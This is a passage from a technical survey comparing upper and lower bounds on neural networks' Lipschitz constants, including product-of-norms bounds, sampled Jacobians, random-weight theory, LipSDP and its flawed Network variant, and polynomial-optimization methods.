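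The ten-layer network's layers are small enough to compute SeqLip exactly. The SeqLip bound is 7.8 times lower than the product of spectral norms but still 144 times too high. Scaman and Virmaux also multiplied the layers' Frobenius norms, a cruder measure of matrix size equal to the square root of the sum of the squared entries. This gave 7.3 million for the ten-layer network, 382 times the product of spectral norms.

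The grid value is a lower bound on the true Lipschitz constant. A ReLU network divides the plane into polygons, each with a single Jacobian, and a grid can miss polygons smaller than its spacing. But even if the ten-layer network's true constant were twice the grid value, the product would still be about 560 times too high.

The largest Jacobian norm found at the data points was 95% of the grid value in the five-layer network but only 59% in the ten-layer one. Using the data points alone would have put the ten-layer overestimation factor at about 1,900 instead of 1,126, which is too high by a factor of about 1.7 and so a modest error next to the overestimate itself.

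Scaman and Virmaux also tried simulated annealing, a random search that sometimes accepts a worse point to escape a local maximum. Gradient ascent on the input would not work, because the Jacobian is constant within each polygon and so gives no direction to follow. Simulated annealing did worse than checking the data points in three of the four networks. In the ten-layer network it stopped at 5.77, a third of the grid value.

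### Convolutional networks on MNIST and ImageNet

A grid cannot cover the input space of an image network, so for four convolutional networks trained on MNIST, Scaman and Virmaux compared the upper bounds only with lower bounds obtained from the data points and from annealing.

| Layers | Product | SeqLip (approximate) | Largest norm at data points | Annealing | Product ÷ annealing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
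| 4 | 174 | 86 | 12.6 | 25.5 | 6.8 |
| 5 | 790 | 335 | 16.8 | 22.2 | 36 |
| 7 | 12,141 | 3,629 | 31.2 | 43.6 | 278 |
| 10 | 4,500,000 | 820,000 | 38.3 | 107.8 | 42,000 |

This time annealing gave higher values than the data points at every depth, 2.8 times as high in the ten-layer network. Scaman and Virmaux think these values are probably still too low, given how annealing performed with two inputs. If it again found only a third of the true constant, the overestimate for the ten-layer network would be a factor of about 14,000. Annealing may well have found an even smaller fraction, because the MNIST networks have 784 inputs instead of two.

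For the ten-layer network, the overestimation factor lies between about 5, the minimum implied by SeqLip, and 42,000. The minimum is itself approximate because Scaman and Virmaux used gradient ascent and kept only the 200 largest singular values of each large matrix. Both approximations can make the SeqLip value too small, and therefore the minimum too high. With the same approximations, they obtained a SeqLip value of 5.45 million for AlexNet, compared with a product of 36.2 million, but they had no lower bound on the Lipschitz constant from which to calculate a maximum factor.

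Zou, Balan and Singh (2018), in *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured a lower bound on AlexNet's Lipschitz constant, using different weights and only the five convolutional layers. The layer norms were 0.26, 6.78, 6.54, 13.4 and 16.1, which multiply to about 2,510. The largest Jacobian norm at 500 random photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, was 1.44, so the product overestimates the Lipschitz constant by a factor of at most about 1,700. Whether pixel values run from 0 to 255 or from 0 to 1 doesn't affect this ratio, because it scales the product and the Jacobian norm equally.

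They also took a million pairs of photographs and divided the distance between the two outputs by the distance between the two inputs. The largest ratio was 0.0073, about 200 times smaller than the largest Jacobian norm. The direction the network amplifies most varies from image to image, and the amplification drops off quickly away from the image, so two unrelated photographs are too far apart to show it. Khromov and Singh likewise got worse estimates from pairs than from Jacobians.

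For GoogLeNet, a deeper image classifier, Zou and colleagues give only a lower bound from pairs of inputs. The product of its layer norms has 21 factors, none above 7.7, and comes to 9.67 × 10¹². The largest ratio among the million pairs was 0.048, so the product overestimates the Lipschitz constant by at most a factor of about 2 × 10¹⁴. If GoogLeNet's Jacobian norms exceed its pair ratios by a factor of 200, as AlexNet's do, that maximum falls to about 10¹².

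Zou and colleagues attribute the gap to misaligned layers and to ReLU and max-pooling, which tend to bring vectors closer together. To see how much ReLU contributes, they removed it from both networks and measured the pairs again. The largest ratio rose 12-fold in AlexNet and about 23,000-fold in GoogLeNet, but GoogLeNet's product was still nearly 9 billion times the largest ratio. We can't attribute all of this remaining gap to misaligned layers, because even without ReLU, pairs of photographs would miss the direction the network stretches most.

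Zou and colleagues found the same range of Jacobian norms in 50 images from a single class, tench (a fish), as in their full sample of 500 photographs. Fifty images of random noise gave much smaller norms. Zou and colleagues concluded that 1.44 was nearly the true constant, which seems too confident. The experiment shows that more photographs would probably give similar values, and that noise is a poor place to look for large norms, but neither set of images came from a search for inputs with large Jacobians.

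### Forty orders of magnitude in ResNet50

The largest gap comes from Khromov and Singh, who trained ResNet50, an image classifier, on ImageNet. The product of the layer spectral norms exceeded the largest Jacobian norm by about 40 orders of magnitude. They computed Jacobians at 200,000 images and averaged over three training runs. ResNet50 has 50 weight layers, most of them inside residual blocks.

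Overestimating by an average factor of 6.3 at each of 50 layers produces a total overestimate of 10⁴⁰. At initialization, the product was already of order 10²⁷, or about 3.5 per layer.

The network has 1,000 outputs and 150,528 inputs, so its Jacobian at each image is a 1,000 × 150,528 matrix. Khromov and Singh estimate that computing this matrix for all 1.2 million training images, at a single point in training, would take almost as much computation as the whole training run. They also tracked a vision transformer, an image classifier built on self-attention, but computed only a lower bound for it because self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant to use in the product.

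### Can the sampled value stand in for the true constant?

Khromov and Singh argue that the lower bound reflects the "effective" Lipschitz constant on and near the data much more faithfully than the upper bound does. They support this with several checks besides the plane classifier described earlier.

- For small fully connected networks, they added the test set and random mixtures of training and test examples. The largest Jacobian norm stayed much closer to the original lower bound than to the product.
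- For ResNet18, a smaller relative of ResNet50, they took the 1,000 ImageNet images with the largest Jacobian norms and formed a million weighted averages of them. The distribution of norms moved upwards, by less than a factor of 2.
- They also tried adversarially perturbed images from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and inputs from outside the training distribution for another dataset. Both raised the lower bound only marginally.

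This evidence is convincing for the effective constant. Every check gave a slightly larger value, but these increases are negligible next to a gap of 40 orders of magnitude. The Jacobians are therefore a far better guide than the product to how sharply ResNet50 reacts near real photographs.

These checks don't determine the global constant, because they only cover inputs near photographs. A weighted average of two photographs is still close to photographs, and an adversarial example is even closer. The Jacobian norm could be larger elsewhere in the 150,528-dimensional input space. In the previous section's network of 100 alternating units, almost every input had a Jacobian norm of 0, yet the true constant was half the product of the layer spectral norms.

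For ResNet50, the product exceeds the largest sampled sensitivity by a factor of 10⁴⁰, but the true Lipschitz constant could be larger than any sampled sensitivity. Suppose it were 10²⁰ times smaller than the product, halfway between the two on a logarithmic scale. If the network is treated as a plain stack of 50 layers, some input change would then have to get an average of about 40% of the maximum possible stretch per layer. The sampled images fall far short of this, but they don't rule it out. It is reasonable to believe that most of the 40 orders of magnitude are a real overestimate, though the measurement doesn't prove it.

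### Networks with random weights

Mathematicians have proved that when a deep network's weights are random, as they are before training, the largest Jacobian norm over the whole input space is close to the norm at a single input, at least if the layers are extremely wide.

ReLU networks usually start from He initialization, which draws each weight in a square layer with n inputs and n units independently from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 2/n. The estimate 2σ√n from the previous section then gives a spectral norm of 2√2, or about 2.83, whatever the width. For ten such layers, the product of the spectral norms is 2.83¹⁰, or about 33,000.

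Now fix an input and a small change v, and follow v through one layer. Each entry of Wv has variance 2‖v‖²/n. With zero biases, each gate is open with probability one half. Reversing the sign of a unit's weights switches its gate but leaves the square of its entry in Wv the same, so the gates remove half of the squared length on average. The expected squared length after the layer is

n · ½ · 2‖v‖²/n = ‖v‖².

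A typical change therefore keeps its length through every layer, while the product allows it to grow by a factor of 2.83 at each one. Of that factor, 2 comes from misaligned directions, as in the purely linear case, and the remaining √2 comes from the gates.

This calculation gives a typical gain, but the Lipschitz constant depends on the worst change at the worst input. The worst change at one fixed input is still easy to estimate for a network with d inputs, L hidden layers of N units each, and one output, where the hidden weights have variance 2/N and the output weights have variance 1. If the network is wide, a unit change in any input coordinate produces a change of length about 1 at the last hidden layer, which the output weights convert into a roughly standard Gaussian number. The gradient has d such entries, so its length is about √d.

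The Lipschitz constant is hard to find because it depends on the worst of infinitely many inputs, each with its own gates. *Upper and Lower Bounds for the Lipschitz Constant of Random Neural Networks* (Geuchen, Stöger and colleagues, 2023) solves this problem for random networks with one hidden layer. With d inputs and N hidden units, the Lipschitz constant is of order √d with high probability, for almost any choice of biases. When N is larger than d, the product of the layer spectral norms is of order √N, which is too large by a factor of order √(N/d). For 100 inputs and 10,000 hidden units, that factor is of order 10.

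For deeper networks, Geuchen and colleagues proved a lower bound of √d/4, provided that the biases are symmetric around zero and N is at least a constant times dL². Their upper bound on the expected Lipschitz constant was

C · (2√2)ᴸ · √L · √(ln(eN/(d + 1))) · √d,

where C is a fixed number. The base 2√2 is the spectral norm of one hidden layer, so this bound grows with depth about as fast as the product does. The result left open whether a deep random network really is exponentially steep at some rare input or whether the proof was too generous.

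For very wide networks without biases, the proof was too generous. Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal estimates for the ℓᵖ-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, proved that the Lipschitz constant is, with high probability, of order

√(d · ln(eL)).

The upper and lower bounds are the same expression up to a fixed factor. Going from one hidden layer to 100 multiplies that expression by 2.4 and the product of layer spectral norms by about 5 × 10⁴⁴.

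The proof of the upper bound reduces the infinite set of inputs to a finite one. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying the input by a positive number switches no gates, so every Jacobian occurs at some input of length 1. These inputs form a sphere, which a finite set of points can approximate closely. The boundary where a first-layer gate switches is a random plane through the origin, and the share of such planes that separate two points on the sphere is proportional to the distance between the points. Nearby inputs therefore have nearly the same first-layer gates open, and a longer argument shows the same for deeper layers. Since the gradient can't change much between neighbouring points, Dudley's inequality bounds its largest size over the sphere using the number of points needed to cover the sphere at each scale.

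The gradient at a single input gives a lower bound of order √d, which is smaller than the true constant by at most a factor of order √(ln(eL)). So in these networks Khromov and Singh's inference holds for the whole input space, and one test point is almost enough to support it.

Biases make the result less precise. The lower bound holds for any choice of biases, because adding biases to a ReLU network never lowers its Lipschitz constant. For biases drawn from a fixed symmetric distribution such as a Gaussian, Dirksen and colleagues prove an upper bound of order √d · (√L + √(ln N)), which grows with the square root of the depth but is still far smaller than the product.

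For networks without biases, the matching upper and lower bounds require the width N to be at least a constant times dL⁶ ln(eL). For MNIST images and ten hidden layers, that is about 2.6 billion units per layer before multiplying by the constant. The upper bound alone needs L⁴ ln²(eL) in place of L⁶ ln(eL), or about 86 million units, again before the constant. No ordinary network is this wide, so at practical widths the theorem doesn't rule out a rare steep input, though such conditions often reflect the method of proof more than the behaviour of the network.

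### What training does to the ratio

Training changes the weights, so the layers may no longer be independent. Khromov and Singh tracked both bounds while training two fully connected networks on MNIST1D, a small synthetic dataset modelled on handwritten digits. They say that the bounds start from similar values and "rapidly drift apart", which is true of the difference between the bounds but not of their ratio.

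| Hidden width | Growth of sampled lower bound | Growth of product | Change in ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 63× | 66× | × 1.05 |
| 65,536 | 40× | 10× | × 0.25 |

During training, the ratio of the product to the sampled lower bound hardly changed in the narrower network but fell to a quarter of its initial value in the wider one. Since the product can't be smaller than the lower bound, the wider network's ratio must have been at least about 4 at the start.

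In ResNet50, by contrast, the ratio very probably grew by many orders of magnitude during training. The product was of order 10²⁷ at initialization, so a gap of 40 orders of magnitude at that point would have required a largest Jacobian norm of about 10⁻¹³. A modest change per layer is enough to produce such growth, since a bound that loosens by a factor of 1.8 at each of 50 layers loosens by a factor of about 10¹³ overall.

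The product can still be useful for comparing networks of the same depth. Khromov and Singh trained convolutional networks of increasing width on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. Both bounds and the test loss rose until the network had just enough capacity to fit the training set, then fell as it grew wider. But in the MNIST1D results the two bounds changed at very different rates, so an increase in the product alone is weak evidence that the function has become steeper.

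They also limit how far the theorems on random weights apply to trained networks. Even at a width of 65,536, the sampled lower bound grew 40-fold during training. A small Lipschitz constant at initialization would carry over if a sufficiently wide network stayed close to its starting point during training, as many theoretical papers assume. Dirksen and colleagues leave the extension to trained ReLU networks for future work.

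## Semidefinite programming for a tighter global bound

The product bound ignores slope restriction. The slope of a ReLU, tanh or sigmoid unit lies between 0 and 1, so the unit can pass on all, part or none of a change but never reverse it. Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, used this property to build LipSDP, a semidefinite program that bounds the Lipschitz constant. A semidefinite program is a convex optimization problem that requires a matrix to have no negative eigenvalues. Because it is convex, a solver can find its global minimum.

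### From slopes to a matrix inequality

Take a network with one hidden layer, feed it two inputs x and y, and write d for their difference. The value entering a hidden unit changes by some amount v, and the unit's output changes by a. The bias is the same for both inputs and cancels, so the vector of all the v's is W₁d. Slope restriction puts a somewhere between 0 and v, whether v is positive or negative. A single quadratic inequality covers both cases:

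a(v − a) ≥ 0.

For an activation whose slopes lie between α and β, the inequality is (a − αv)(βv − a) ≥ 0.

The network's output changes by W₂a, where a now stands for the vector of all the units' changes. We want to prove that ‖W₂a‖² ≤ γ‖d‖² for some number γ, since √γ is then an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. LipSDP gives each unit i a multiplier tᵢ, which must not be negative, and requires that

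‖W₂a‖² − γ‖d‖² + 2·Σ tᵢaᵢ(vᵢ − aᵢ) ≤ 0

for all vectors d and a, with v = W₁d. When d and a come from two actual inputs, every term in the sum is at least 0, so the rest of the expression must be at most 0. That gives ‖W₂a‖² ≤ γ‖d‖², as we wanted.

The left-hand side is a quadratic function of the entries of d and a. It is never positive exactly when its matrix has no positive eigenvalue. With T for the diagonal matrix of multipliers, and a semicolon between the two rows of blocks, this condition is

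[ −γI, W₁ᵀT ; TW₁, W₂ᵀW₂ − 2T ] ⪯ 0.

The symbol ⪯ 0 means "has no positive eigenvalue". Both γ and the multipliers enter the matrix linearly, so finding the smallest γ is a semidefinite program.

For deeper networks, LipSDP adds a sum of slope inequalities for each hidden layer and replaces ‖W₂a‖² with the squared change in the final output. If aₖ is the change in the outputs of layer k, and a₀ = d, then the value entering each unit of layer k changes by the matching entry of Wₖaₖ₋₁. The matrix has one row for each input and each hidden unit, which makes 984 rows for the MNIST classifier on which Kuang and colleagues tested rescaling. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) calls this growth with depth the main drawback of LipSDP's matrix inequality.

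### Two networks with two hidden units

Two small networks show where LipSDP helps and where it doesn't. Each has one input, two ReLU units, one output and a product bound of √2 · √2 = 2.

The difference network is

f(x) = ReLU(x + b₁) − ReLU(x + b₂).

Its incoming weights are (1, 1) and its outgoing weights are (1, −1). If the biases differ, there is a range of inputs for which exactly one unit is on, and the slope there is 1 or −1. The slope is 0 everywhere else, so the true constant is 1. Diagonal rescaling can't lower the product bound. If we multiply the outgoing weights by λ₁ and λ₂ and divide the incoming ones by the same numbers, the product of norms becomes

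√(λ₁² + λ₂²) · √(1/λ₁² + 1/λ₂²),

which is at least 2 by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

LipSDP gives 1. With both multipliers equal to 1 and γ = 1, the left-hand side of its inequality simplifies to

(a₁ − a₂)² − d² + 2a₁(d − a₁) + 2a₂(d − a₂) = −(d − a₁ − a₂)²,

which is never positive. The reason is simple: both units receive the same change d, and each passes on between none and all of it, so the two amounts can't differ by more than d.

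The gain depends on the slopes never being negative. If each unit computed the absolute value of its input, the slopes would range from −1 to 1. Between the two kinks, one unit would have slope 1 and the other −1, so their difference would have slope 2 or −2, and the product bound would be exact. For slopes between −1 and 1, the inequality for one unit is v² − a² ≥ 0, which means only that the unit doesn't enlarge the change in its input. With one hidden layer, the semidefinite program then returns exactly the best product bound after diagonal rescaling. Any improvement LipSDP makes beyond rescaling in such a network therefore comes from excluding negative slopes.

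Now change one incoming weight to −1 and remove the biases:

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x.

This identity network has a true constant of 1, but LipSDP returns 2. Its optimum is γ = 4, with both multipliers equal to 2, and the left-hand side becomes

−(2d − a₁ + a₂)² − 2(a₁ + a₂)².

No smaller γ is possible. The values entering the two units change by d and −d. The slope inequalities allow both units to pass on their full changes, which would change the output by d − (−d) = 2d. But the units are never on together, because one is on when x is positive and the other when x is negative. The slope inequalities can't express this because they contain only changes in the values, not the values themselves.

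### One multiplier per unit, or one per layer

Fazlyab and colleagues proposed three variants of the program. LipSDP-Neuron, the version above, has one multiplier per hidden unit. LipSDP-Layer uses the same multiplier for every unit in a layer, which makes it faster but looser. LipSDP-Network adds a multiplier for every pair of units, so the number of multipliers grows quadratically with the number of hidden units. This last variant isn't valid, although Fazlyab and colleagues presented it as the most accurate of the three.

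With one hidden layer, we can work out how much LipSDP-Layer can gain. If every multiplier equals t, the matrix inequality is equivalent to

W₂ᵀW₂ + k·W₁W₁ᵀ ⪯ 2t·I, where k = t²/γ.

The smallest suitable t is half the largest eigenvalue of the left-hand side. That eigenvalue is at least the larger of ‖W₂‖² and k‖W₁‖², and at most their sum. Since √γ = t/√k, the best bound lies between half the product of the layer norms and the full product. LipSDP-Layer can therefore tighten the product bound by at most a factor of 2 in such a network.

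LipSDP-Neuron has no such limit. Kuang and colleagues point out that diagonal rescaling doesn't affect its bound, because the multipliers can absorb each unit's scale. The table also includes four of the example networks from the section on the causes of the overestimate.

| Network | Product | LipSDP-Layer | LipSDP-Neuron | True constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x + b₁) − ReLU(x + b₂), unequal biases | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
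| ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| ReLU(2x₁) − ReLU(x₂) | 2.83 | 2.47 | 2.24 | 2.24 |
| diag(10, 1), then diag(1, 10) | 100 | 50.5 | 10 | 10 |
| Two opposite shears with ReLU between | 102 | 51 | 10.05 | 10.05 |
| 100 units of alternating sign, equal biases | 100 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

LipSDP-Neuron is exact in four of the six rows. In each of the other two, it equals the largest Jacobian norm over all gate settings, but no input produces the setting that attains this maximum.

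The method also extends to other activations, such as MaxMin, which sorts its inputs in pairs. Each output then depends on two inputs, so the slope inequality for a single unit doesn't apply. *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* (2024) derives different quadratic inequalities for activations outside the slope-restricted class, and also gives bounds for inputs measured by their largest entry. In its experiments, the product of layer norms was reasonably accurate for networks with few layers but very loose for deep ones. The semidefinite bounds were significantly tighter but took more computation.

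### Why the Network variant fails

LipSDP-Network relies on all hidden units applying the same activation φ. If two units receive the values p and q from one input, the points (p, φ(p)) and (q, φ(q)) lie on the same curve, so slope restriction applies to the difference between them. The reasoning is correct up to this point.

But a Lipschitz bound compares two inputs, and the proof by Fazlyab and colleagues applies the argument to how each unit changes between them. One unit may move along a flat part of the activation curve while another moves along a steep part. Their changes then follow different functions, and nothing restricts the slope between those changes.

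Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020), in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, found a counterexample with two ReLU units. The value entering one unit rises from −1.5 to 0, and the value entering the other rises from 0 to 1. The first unit's output doesn't change, while the second's rises by 1. So the first unit has the larger change in its input, by 0.5, but the smaller change in its output, by 1. A slope between 0 and 1 would require the unit with the larger input change to have the larger output change too, or an equal one. Putting the numbers into the coupled inequality gives −3, where the lemma promises a value of at least 0. (Pauli and colleagues print −2, but the sign is what matters.)

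They also give a complete network for which the resulting bound is wrong:

f(x) = tanh(x + 1) − tanh(x − 1) − 0.5.

The function f closely follows a cosine for x between −π/2 and π/2, and its steepest slope is about 0.93. Yet LipSDP-Network accepts any positive number, however small, as an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of f. Both units have the same incoming weight, so their inputs always change by the same amount. The coupled inequality then implies that their outputs also change by the same amount, which would make f constant.

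Our difference network has the same structure, so LipSDP-Network would give it a Lipschitz constant of 0 when the true value is 1. Pauli and colleagues corrected the theorem by allowing only diagonal matrices T, and the Neuron and Layer variants remain valid under this restriction. Any bound from LipSDP-Network needs recomputing because it may be too small, which could make a certificate based on it false.

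Units can still share valid inequalities. In *A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations*, Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues (2024) describe every quadratic inequality that the changes in a layer of ReLU units always satisfy. On one small network, adding some of the new inequalities lowered the bound by about 6%, from 1.2528 to 1.1817. They call the example academic, so it is weak evidence of the likely gain in a trained image classifier.

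### The original experiments

Fazlyab and colleagues trained networks with five hidden layers on MNIST, each to a test accuracy above 97%. LipSDP-Neuron gave tighter bounds than both SeqLip, which optimizes the gates layer by layer, and Combettes and Pesquet's correction. The counterexample doesn't affect this result because it concerns the Neuron variant.

They also claimed that their bounds were nearly equal to the true Lipschitz constants, but the evidence doesn't support this for ReLU networks. They compared their bounds with the norm of the multiplied-out weight matrices, ‖Wₙ⋯W₁‖, which they, like Zhou and Schoellig, treated as a lower bound on the true constant. In our identity network, this norm, the LipSDP bound and the product bound are all 2, but the true constant is 1.

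With large enough positive biases, every ReLU unit is active for some range of inputs, and the Jacobian there is Wₙ⋯W₁. LipSDP ignores biases, so its bound must hold for those biases too and can't fall below ‖Wₙ⋯W₁‖. The same is true of any method that uses only the weights of a ReLU network, so when LipSDP's bound is close to ‖Wₙ⋯W₁‖, no such method could give a much tighter one.

Fazlyab and colleagues measured computing times in separate experiments, using a nine-core processor with 16 gigabytes of memory. They timed both valid variants, first on networks with a single hidden layer of increasing width, then on networks of increasing depth with 100 units per layer.

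| Hidden layers | Units per layer | LipSDP-Neuron (seconds) | LipSDP-Layer (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 5.22 | 2.85 |
| 1 | 1,500 | 82.12 | 58.61 |
| 1 | 3,000 | 734.63 | 473.25 |
| 5 | 100 | 20.33 | 3.41 |
| 100 | 100 | 135.85 | 40.39 |
| 500 | 100 | 707.56 | 216.49 |

Doubling the width of a single hidden layer from 1,500 to 3,000 units made LipSDP-Neuron about nine times slower. Yet the deepest network, with 500 layers and 50,000 hidden units, took slightly less time than the single layer of 3,000. Fazlyab and colleagues had split the deep networks into pieces of five layers, bounded each piece separately and multiplied the results. Multiplying can loosen the bound at every cut, because the directions that adjacent pieces stretch most may not align. A bound for 500 layers is therefore practical to compute, but the running times don't show whether it is tight.

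In another experiment, Fazlyab and colleagues split a network of 100 hidden layers into pieces of six layers. Kuang and colleagues cite the resulting plot, Figure 2b, as evidence that the product bound can be too large by a factor of more than 10²⁰. Fazlyab and colleagues don't state this factor in their text or caption, so it comes from Kuang and colleagues' reading of the plot. The factor is plausible, because the earlier estimate of one doubling per random layer gives a ratio of about 10³⁰ for 100 layers. But the network's true constant is unknown, and its weights were untrained random draws from a normal distribution, so the plot is not evidence about trained networks.

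Fazlyab and colleagues also used LipSDP to compare training methods, and found lower bounds for networks trained to resist small changes to their input than for networks trained in the usual way. Networks with leaky ReLU, which has a small positive slope for negative inputs instead of 0, had higher bounds than ReLU networks of the same shape. Leaky ReLU has a narrower range of slopes, which could only have lowered the bound if the weights were the same, so the increase must come from the trained weights.

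### How close LipSDP comes to the best choice of gates

LipSDP-Neuron can exceed the largest Jacobian norm over all gate settings, even with one hidden layer. One example is a network with two inputs, two ReLU units and no biases. The units' incoming weight vectors have length 1 and lie 120 degrees apart, and both outgoing weights are 1. The gradient has length 1 when only one unit is on, and also when both are on, because the two weight vectors add up to a vector of length 1. The true Lipschitz constant and the largest Jacobian norm over all gate settings are therefore both 1. The product bound is √3 (about 1.73), and LipSDP-Neuron gives √(9/8) (about 1.06), with both multipliers equal to 1.5.

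To see where the extra 6% comes from, write g₁ and g₂ for the gates. The squared length of the gradient is

g₁² + g₂² − g₁g₂.

Finding its maximum for gates of 0 and 1 is easy with two units but takes exponential time in general. LipSDP in effect solves an easier problem that replaces each gate g with a vector q. The condition g² = g, which holds when g is 0 or 1, becomes ‖q‖² = q·q₀, where q₀ is a fixed unit vector. The product of two gates becomes the inner product of their vectors. Vectors have more freedom than numbers, so the maximum can be larger. When the network has one hidden layer and one output, this problem is the dual of LipSDP, so both have the same optimal value, γ.

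In *A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness* (2022), Wang, Prakriya and Jha use this geometric view to limit how much larger that value can be. The argument turns the vectors back into ordinary gates. For each unit, the vector 2q − q₀ has length 1. We draw a random plane through the origin and open the unit's gate if 2q − q₀ lies on the same side of the plane as q₀. By a theorem of Nesterov, the expected squared length of the gradient is then at least 2/π times the optimum of the vector problem. At least one gate setting must do as well as the average, so

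√γ ≤ √(π/2) · (largest gradient length over all gate settings).

The factor is about 1.25 regardless of the number of hidden units. It applies to any single class score or to the difference between two scores.

The approach also covers inputs measured by their largest entry. The sensitivity of a single output is then the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. We can write this sum as a maximum over plus and minus signs, one for each input, and the easier problem replaces both the signs and the gates with vectors. Grothendieck's inequality, a classical result about this kind of replacement, limits the overestimate to a factor of 1.783.

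These guarantees compare LipSDP's bound with the value for the worst gate setting, even if no input produces that setting. In the network of 100 alternating units with equal biases, LipSDP returns 50, exactly the value for the worst gate setting, but the true constant is 0. The guarantees also cover only networks with one hidden layer, so LipSDP's overestimate could still grow with depth.

### Polynomial optimization

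We can remove the extra 6% in the 120-degree example by multiplying inequalities from different units. For any two numbers g₁ and g₂,

1 − (g₁² + g₂² − g₁g₂) = g₁(1 − g₁) + g₂(1 − g₂) + (1 − g₁)(1 − g₂).

Every term on the right is at least 0 when the gates lie between 0 and 1, so the squared length of the gradient is at most 1. LipSDP can use only the terms that involve a single unit, g₁(1 − g₁) and g₂(1 − g₂). The last term combines the two units and is valid because both gates are at most 1.

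Polynomial optimization searches for proofs of this kind automatically. The Jacobian norm of a network is the maximum of a polynomial in the gates and two unit vectors, one for the input direction and one for the output direction. To prove a bound, the method tries to write the bound minus this polynomial as a sum of terms that can't be negative. Allowing products of more inequalities makes the bound tighter, but the amount of computation grows steeply. With 200 gates, a matrix indexed by all monomials in the gates of degree at most 1 has 201 rows, and raising the degree to 2 increases this to 20,301.

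Latorre, Rolland and Cevher introduced LiPopt, a method of this type, in *Lipschitz constant estimation of Neural Networks via sparse polynomial optimization* (2020). "Sparse" refers to networks in which many weights are zero. The polynomial then has fewer terms that link different units, so the program can leave out many products. According to Kuang and colleagues, LiPopt writes the Lipschitz constant as the solution of an NP-hard quadratic problem, then relaxes that problem to a semidefinite program.

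Another possibility is to describe when each gate is open. If z is the value entering a ReLU unit, including the bias, its gate g satisfies

g(g − 1) = 0 and (g − ½)z ≥ 0.

The equation restricts g to 0 or 1, and the inequality makes it 1 when z is positive and 0 when z is negative. Chen, Lasserre and colleagues (2020) use polynomial descriptions of this kind in *Semialgebraic Optimization for Lipschitz Constants of ReLU Networks*. Since z depends on the input and the biases, the program can rule out gate settings that no input produces, which LipSDP can't do.

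In our identity network, both units receive exactly 0 at x = 0, and the conditions then allow both gates to be 1. The maximum is therefore still 2, although the true constant is 1. A bias of −0.001 on each unit removes this case, because the two units can then never both receive a value of 0 or more. The exact polynomial maximum falls to the true constant of 1, while LipSDP still gives 2.

### Biases and the two-copy method

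LipSDP's first step subtracts one input's activations from the other's, which cancels the biases, so its bound must hold for any biases. With the identity network's weights, the worst biases give a Lipschitz constant of 2. If both biases are 1, both units are on for x between −1 and 1, and the network has a slope of 2 there. So 2 is the tightest bound we could get from the weights alone.

Even using every valid inequality about changes wouldn't lower the bound below 2 here. Vahedi Noori and colleagues require each inequality to hold for any two sets of values entering the layer, such as (2, 1) and (1, 2). All four values are positive, so both units pass on their full changes, 1 and −1. Every valid inequality must therefore allow these changes, which in the identity network would move the output by 2 for an input change of 1.

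To do better, we have to keep the activations for the two inputs separate instead of subtracting them at the start. For a single input x, let w₁ = ReLU(x) and w₂ = ReLU(−x). ReLU's output is never negative and never less than its input, and it always equals either its input or 0. For these two units, that means

w₁ ≥ 0, w₁ ≥ x, w₁(w₁ − x) = 0,

w₂ ≥ 0, w₂ ≥ −x, w₂(w₂ + x) = 0.

If we expand (w₁ − w₂ − x)² and use the two equations, we get

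(w₁ − w₂ − x)² = −(w₁ − x)(w₂ + x) − w₁w₂.

The factors in both products on the right are nonnegative, so the right-hand side is at most 0. A square can't be negative, so w₁ − w₂ must equal x. These inequalities alone imply that the network is the identity. Applying them to a second copy of the network with input y gives f(y) = y, so f(x) − f(y) = x − y and the Lipschitz constant is 1. These inequalities are all quadratic, so a semidefinite program that contains both copies can use them to get as close to the true constant as we like.

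To include a unit's bias b in the same scheme, we replace x by x + b, and the bias stays in the inequalities instead of cancelling.

*Lipschitz Bounds for Neural Networks Using a Two-Copy Linear Fractional Transformation* (2026), by Biertümpfel, Hu and Seiler, builds on the idea of two copies. According to Kuang and colleagues, the paper's method wraps an exponential-time algorithm around a semidefinite program to mitigate some of the weaknesses of earlier methods, which include ignored biases and dead units. The exponential running time seriously restricts the method's use on large networks.

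Using relations between units takes a lot of computation even without a search of that kind. Vahedi Noori and colleagues also describe every quadratic inequality that the inputs and outputs of a ReLU layer satisfy at a single input. To check whether an inequality is in this complete set, we must test one matrix condition for every pattern of positive and negative inputs, or 2ⁿ conditions for n units. *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) bounds the outputs a network can reach rather than its Lipschitz constant. It calls the complete set computationally prohibitive across all hidden units, so it divides the units into small blocks and uses the additional inequalities only within each block. A block of five units has 32 sign patterns, whereas a single layer of 100 units has about 10³⁰.

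## Making the tighter bounds work on deep and wide networks

LipSDP becomes impractical for large networks because its matrix and its number of multipliers both grow with the number of hidden units. With 100 hidden layers of 100 units, LipSDP-Neuron needs 10,000 multipliers and a matrix with more than 10,000 rows. At eight bytes per entry, one full copy of that matrix takes 800 megabytes. A standard solver also works with a system of equations that links every pair of multipliers and is about the same size as the matrix.

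In *ECLipsE*, Xu and Sivaranjani (2024) state that the computation grows as n⁴m⁴ for n hidden layers of m units, so doubling either the depth or the width multiplies it by 16. In a follow-up, *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025), they call the growth with depth exponential, but their formula is a polynomial. In their tests on networks with 80 units per layer and a 15-minute time limit, LipSDP-Neuron failed at 30 layers and LipSDP-Layer at 50.

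### Splitting the network, or splitting the constraint

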